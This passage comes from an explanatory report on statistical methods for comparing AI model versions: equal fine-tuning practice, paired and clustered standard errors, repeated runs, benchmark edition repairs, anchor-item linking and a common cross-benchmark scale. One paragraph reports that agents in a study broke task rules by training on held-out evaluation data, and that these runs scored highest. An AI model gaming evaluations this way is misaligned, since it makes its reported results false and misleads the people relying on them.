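Even an ability that comes from teaching does not count as a capability gain under the definition used here if the old version reaches the same level with equal practice. The ability still helps users who never train a model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary test as a measure of readiness for use. A useful report gives both the gap between the versions as delivered and the gap after equal practice.

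Most of the evidence comes from small open models, many of them now old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 chat models, which were also small by current standards. Practice reduced the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. These older studies don't establish how much equal practice would change a comparison between two recent versions. It may change little if the developers have trained both versions heavily on every common type of task. The correction could be larger for a new kind of agent task that only one developer has prepared for.

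### Closed models and examples in the prompt

Outsiders often can't train closed models. In May 2026, OpenAI told developers it was changing access to its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Microsoft has extended training for current customers of two older OpenAI models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), but that doesn't help someone who wants to compare the newest versions.

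A weaker substitute is to put the same practice in every prompt:

1. Write several worked examples of the same type as the test items, including any common trap, and keep them out of the scored set.
2. Add an exact description of the answer format.
3. Give every version the same examples in the same order.
4. Repeat the test with no examples, with five and with 20, and with a second set of examples.

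If the gap between versions shrinks as the number of examples grows, format familiarity probably accounts for part of it. If the gap is still shrinking at 20 examples, what remains overestimates the capability gain. If the gap doesn't change, the versions may really differ in ability, or the examples may be too weak a form of practice.

A tester can't assume that a handful of worked examples makes two model versions equally prepared. In the main study, the gaps of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K appeared even though every prompt already contained five worked examples. Those were base models, however, and current chat models may learn more from examples.

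Testers can also ask the same questions in a format that neither developer is likely to have used in training, such as a delivery table with one missing entry. If version B's lead shrinks, part of it probably depended on the usual format. But the new format may be harder to follow, so testers should check that answers marked wrong have errors in substance, not just layout.

### The invented team gives both versions practice

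The provider in the invented example still allows customers to train both versions. The team writes a separate set of practice problems, checks that none resembles the 400 fresh items, and trains a copy of each version until its score on the problems set aside stops rising. It then runs both copies on the fresh items with P2:

| | Before practice | After practice | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
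| Version A | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| Version B | 66 | 66.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between the versions | 5 | 3.5 | |

Version A gained more from practice, as you would expect if version B's developer had already trained it on similar tasks. With P2, the gap between the versions falls from 5 points to 3.5, so the team attributes 1.5 points to format familiarity. That is six items out of 400, which could easily be chance. The remaining 3.5 points are 14 items.

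## Comparing versions item by item and linking revised tests

After equal practice, version A in the invented example scores 63% on the 400 fresh items and version B scores 66.5%. These percentages don't show whether B solves everything A solves plus 14 more items, or a rather different set. The team saved every answer, so it can count:

| | Version B right | Version B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
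| Version A right | 219 | 33 | 252 |
| Version A wrong | 47 | 101 | 148 |
| Total | 266 | 134 | 400 |

Version B solves 47 items that A misses, and A solves 33 that B misses. The 14-item gap comes entirely from these 80 items, which are 20% of the test.

### The standard error of a paired difference

To compare the versions item by item, the team gives each item a 1 if only B solves it, a −1 if only A does, and a 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the gap, and its standard error depends mainly on how often the versions disagree:

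standard error = √((share of items in dispute − gap²) / number of items) = √((0.20 − 0.035²) / 400) = 2.2 points

The 95% interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.9 to 7.9 points. It includes zero, so the two versions may be equally good. If a fair coin flip decided which version got each of the 80 disputed items right, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would occur about one time in seven.

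*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same items. If the team combined the separate error bars of the two scores, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the interval would run from −3.1 to 10.1. Those error bars include variation from drawing an easy or hard set of items, which moves both scores together and hardly affects the gap. Without pairing, the team would need about 920 items for each version to get the same precision. Pairing helps less when different items are hard for each version, and it would not help at all if the versions' results were unrelated.

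With 1,600 items, the same gap and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 5.7 and exclude zero. Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / gap²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap at 80%. Detecting a gap of 3.5 points with 20% disagreement takes about 1,300 items. The team could have calculated before it started that 400 were too few.

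Pairing also makes the team's earlier estimates more precise. The team had attributed 4 points to version B's fit to the old items, with a standard error of 4.8 if all four scores were independent. If the versions disagree on 20% of each set of items, pairing within each set reduces the standard error to 3.1, though the estimate is still compatible with zero.

### Items that share a source

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. To allow for this, the tester calculates a clustered standard error. The tester subtracts the average difference from each item's difference, adds up the results within each group of related items, and squares each group's total. The tester then adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the number of items.

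The correction can be large. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for one model's score, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, a set of reading exams, it grew by only 10%.

The invented team's writers produced 400 separate items. If they had instead written 100 templates with four variants each, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.3 within a template, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 points and the interval would run from −2.5 to 9.5.

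### Repeated runs

A model that picks its words partly at random can solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from having only 400 items. In a worked example by Miller, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per item cut the variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

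The standard error must be calculated from each item's average score across its repeated answers. Treating 400 items with ten answers each as 4,000 independent results makes the standard error far too small. Miller also advises against making the model less random just to steady the score, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the differences between items.

If half the variance in the invented team's item differences comes from such randomness, ten runs per version would reduce the standard error from 2.2 to about 1.7 points. With the same gap, the interval would barely exclude zero. The interval would still not account for randomness in training. A second copy of version A, trained on the same problems in a different order, might score a point higher or lower.

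Agents vary more, because an early choice can change the rest of a long task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation on one task, which was to improve code that trains a model to predict late flights. They ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times with the same settings. They scored each result on a million flights the agent never saw, using AUC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

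Identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 range of the six pairings' averages. When each pairing was run three times, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. A tester would need an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the observed differences between them. A larger model from the same family did better by an average of 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but the smaller model still came out ahead 28% of the time when each was run once.

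Rule-breaking made the best results even less trustworthy. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules by training on data reserved for evaluation or calculating features from the data they had to predict. These included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A tester who keeps only the best run could easily report a rule violation as progress.

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs fewer repeats, because random variation on different tasks partly cancels out. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs.

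### Reliable change on single items

The invented team's 33 lost items could be real losses or bad luck on one run. Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a group of patients improves on average but some patients seem to get worse. They use the reliable change index, which divides a patient's change by the typical size of a change due to measurement error alone. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to language models, with each item in the place of a patient:

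reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) / S

S = √(E₁² + E₂²), where E = SD × √(1 − r) for each version

SD is the standard deviation of the shares correct across items. The reliability r measures how closely the two halves of a version's answers agree, and is 1 for perfect agreement. An item counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question ten times. In both comparisons, he counted an item as changed only if its results shifted by at least two answers in ten.

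| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Items analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably worse | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points therefore hid much larger changes in both directions. Qwen 3 improved on 306 items and got worse on 254, for a net gain of 52. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, so a law firm that upgraded Qwen because of the higher average might have gotten worse results.

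A single run is a poor guide to which items changed. Cacioli also tested the Llama pair once, with each model always choosing its most likely next word. This run showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 items that had reliably changed in the ten-answer test. Of the 329 items that flipped in the single run, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Part of the mismatch may come from the settings, because the ten-answer test let the models choose their words more randomly.

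These figures make the size of the movement look more certain than it is. They exclude more than half of each set, the items that both versions always got right or always got wrong. With those items included, 72% showed no reliable change for Qwen. For Llama, the paper's counts of changed items conflict. The percentages in the table correspond to 591, but another passage gives 426.

The index also uses one value of S for every item, although chance matters most on items that a model solves about half the time. If both Llama versions had exactly a 50% chance of solving an item, their numbers of correct answers out of ten would still differ by two or more about half the time, which would count as a reliable change. The Qwen result is safer because half of its reliably changed items moved by at least nine answers in ten, which chance can't explain.

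Regression to the mean also explains some of the pattern. Items that an old version rarely solves include some on which it was unlucky, and those tend to look better on any second test. Among the items that Llama 3 solved at most twice in ten attempts, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it solved at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. To learn whether a new version gains mainly on hard items, a tester should use one batch of runs to sort the items by difficulty and another to measure the change. This removes the effect of luck, but scores that start at 0% still cannot fall.

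The two pairs of models were compressed and had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the amount of movement may be quite different in leading models. The method requires only repeated answers to each item, and Cacioli estimates that three per item are enough for a reliability of 0.90.

### Repairs that change the score

An item-by-item comparison doesn't work if the items have changed between the two runs. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released edition 2.1 of its command-line test, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in edition 2.0. Some tasks depended on outside software or websites that had since changed. Others allowed too little time or memory, or had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task specified a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, but its test required a different language.

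In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the faults by having AI agents examine each task along with user complaints and records of earlier attempts, and having a program rerun the reference solution. People reviewed every proposed repair. Some repairs changed success rates substantially. Averaged over all the agents tested, the rate rose from 5% to 80% on a task to write one file that works in both C and Python. It fell from 53% to 37% on a document-formatting task because the old test had accepted wrong answers.

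The repairs did not raise every model's score. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores on both editions for 14 combinations of model and scaffold, and the changes range from −0.9 to +12.1 points, averaging about 4.8. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in the Claude Code scaffold but 0.9 in the Terminus 2 scaffold.

The choice of edition can even decide which of two models looks better. These are the results for two OpenAI models in the same scaffold:

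| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on edition 2.0 | 73.3% | 76.0% | 2.7 |
| Both on edition 2.1 | 79.1% | 77.3% | −1.8 |
| Old model on 2.0, new model on 2.1 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |

With 89 tasks, none of these gaps is clearly different from zero. But anyone who compared the new model's score with the old model's published result would report a 4-point gain that neither edition supports.

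Adding a fixed number of points to old scores would not solve this, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both editions, and the two weakest scored lower on the new one. The overall order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958), although some agents moved by up to three places. The old ranking is therefore still a fair guide to large differences, but not to small ones between neighbouring versions.

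Two sensible repairs of the same fault can also produce tests of different difficulty. When the instructions and the test disagree, a maintainer can add the missing requirement to the instructions or change the test to accept any correct solution. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that had published its own repaired edition, added to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test, because spelling out what the test expects gives away part of the solution.

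Some maintainers don't connect their editions at all. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents can speed up 32 scientific programs. Edition 1.1 changed the task descriptions and fixed problems with the checking, timing and computing environment. Results from the two editions are "reported separately and never combined". Keeping them separate is the right default when changes affect so much of a small test.

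If the old model version is still available, the tester can rerun it on the new edition of the test. Saved answers are enough if a repair changed only the test program, but new instructions or time limits require new runs, because the agent might have worked differently under them.

### Linking two editions through anchor items

If the old version is no longer available, the tester can still use anchor items, which appear unchanged in both editions of the test. School testing often relies on them. In *The Impact of Anchor Item Exposure on Mean/Sigma Linking*, Barri describes the usual design, in which two groups take different tests that share some items, a year apart. The shared items show how much the groups differ in ability, and the tester can then work out how much the tests differ in difficulty.

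The simplest way to do this uses the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each version an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula is equivalent to log odds = θ − b, where the log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. So a version has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals its ability.

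Suppose an old version scored 60% both on the first edition and on the 40 items that later became anchors. A new version scores 70% on the anchors and 60% on the second edition's new items.

1. On the anchors, the old version's log odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and the new version's are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The new version is ahead by 0.44.
2. On the new items, the new version's log odds are only 0.41. Its ability is the same, so these items must be harder than the anchors by 0.44.
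3. The old version's log odds on the new items would therefore be 0.44 lower than on the anchors, or just below zero. This corresponds to a score of 49%.

Both versions scored 60% on the items that were new in their own edition, but linking the editions puts the new version 11 points ahead. The example treats all anchors as equally hard, whereas a full analysis estimates each anchor's difficulty. A full analysis also needs far more than 40 anchors, because with so few, the lead of 0.44 has a standard error of almost 0.5 if the two scores are independent.

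The Rasch model doesn't account for guessing, which matters on multiple-choice tests. Waterbury and DeMars (2021) simulated school tests in *Anchors aweigh* and found that guessing made the model underestimate growth, and that easy anchor items reduced the error.

Models can also link two editions of a test if the same ones run on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this is much easier than in human testing, where people can rarely answer every item. But the models have to be varied. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to their 19 agents, which predicts an agent's score on edition 2.1 by multiplying its score on edition 2.0 by 1.04 and adding 2.1 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the line predicts 62.4%, but the real score was 70.1%. That error of nearly 8 points is larger than most gaps between successive model versions.

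*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines links between editions of several AI measures and recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance to cover the whole range of scores and several model families. Most links today rely on whatever models happen to have results on both editions.

### Leaked anchors

Anchors have to stay in use for years, so they are especially likely to leak. Suppose ten of the 40 anchors entered the new version's training data, and it solves all ten. It still solves 70% of the other 30, so its anchor score rises to 31 out of 40, or 77.5%, and its lead over the old version grows from 0.44 to 0.83. The link then makes the new items look harder than they are, and the old version's predicted score on them drops from 49% to 40%. The new version appears to have gained 20 points instead of 11.

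The mistake affects every other model version tested on the new edition. Because the edition's items now seem too hard, any score on them converts into too high an ability, even for a model that never saw the anchors. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, simulated cheating on human tests and found the same effect, with cheating raising the adjusted scores of everyone who took the compromised test.

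A leaked anchor becomes much easier for the new version only. To check an anchor, the tester estimates the new version's ability from the other anchors and predicts its result on this one. If the old version solved the anchor in three of ten runs and the new version has a lead of 0.44, the new version should solve it in about four of ten. Ten successes would be very suspicious. The tester should then run the item on other recent models. If it has become easier for all of them, the cause is more likely to be a change in the test, such as an updated software package.

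*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a formal version of this check to find items that become unusually hard or easy in translation. It links the languages through the most stable quarter of the items, calculates how far each remaining item's difficulty has shifted, and limits the share of false alarms to 5%. The same calculation works for model versions, but it needs results from many models or many runs to estimate each item's difficulty.

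An anchor can also become easier for one version because the developer trained that version in a useful skill. If the suspicious items all involve dates, the version may have become better at dates. Prompting it to complete the items from their first halves, as the invented team did earlier, can help distinguish such a gain from memorization of the items.

Testers usually remove suspicious anchors, but Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, warns that the remaining ones may no longer resemble the whole test. If only easy warehouse questions are left, the team can learn little from the link about the rest of the edition. The team's money is then better spent on new items given to both model versions than on a damaged link.

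### Epoch AI's common scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI has extended the idea of linking from editions of one test to dozens of different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 published and in-house scores. Their formula resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

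C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. Models with results on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare an early model that fails every item on a recent benchmark with a recent model for which the early benchmarks are too easy.

Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

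The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A version that improved only at programming could therefore move up or down the index depending on which benchmarks its testers had run.

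The general order of models seems reliable. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a separate collection of agent results and ranked 74 models in much the same order (rank correlation 0.84). But this agreement gives little reassurance about comparisons between versions, because training on common types of task would raise scores in both collections, and both indexes would count the rise as capability.

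The index also uses whole-benchmark averages, so it can't be used to detect a leaked item, and many of the outside scores come from different scaffolds and prompts. It is useful for following progress over several years, when the gains are large compared with these errors. To tell whether a 3.5-point gap between two neighbouring versions is real, readers would need both versions' answers to the same items, which the index doesn't contain.
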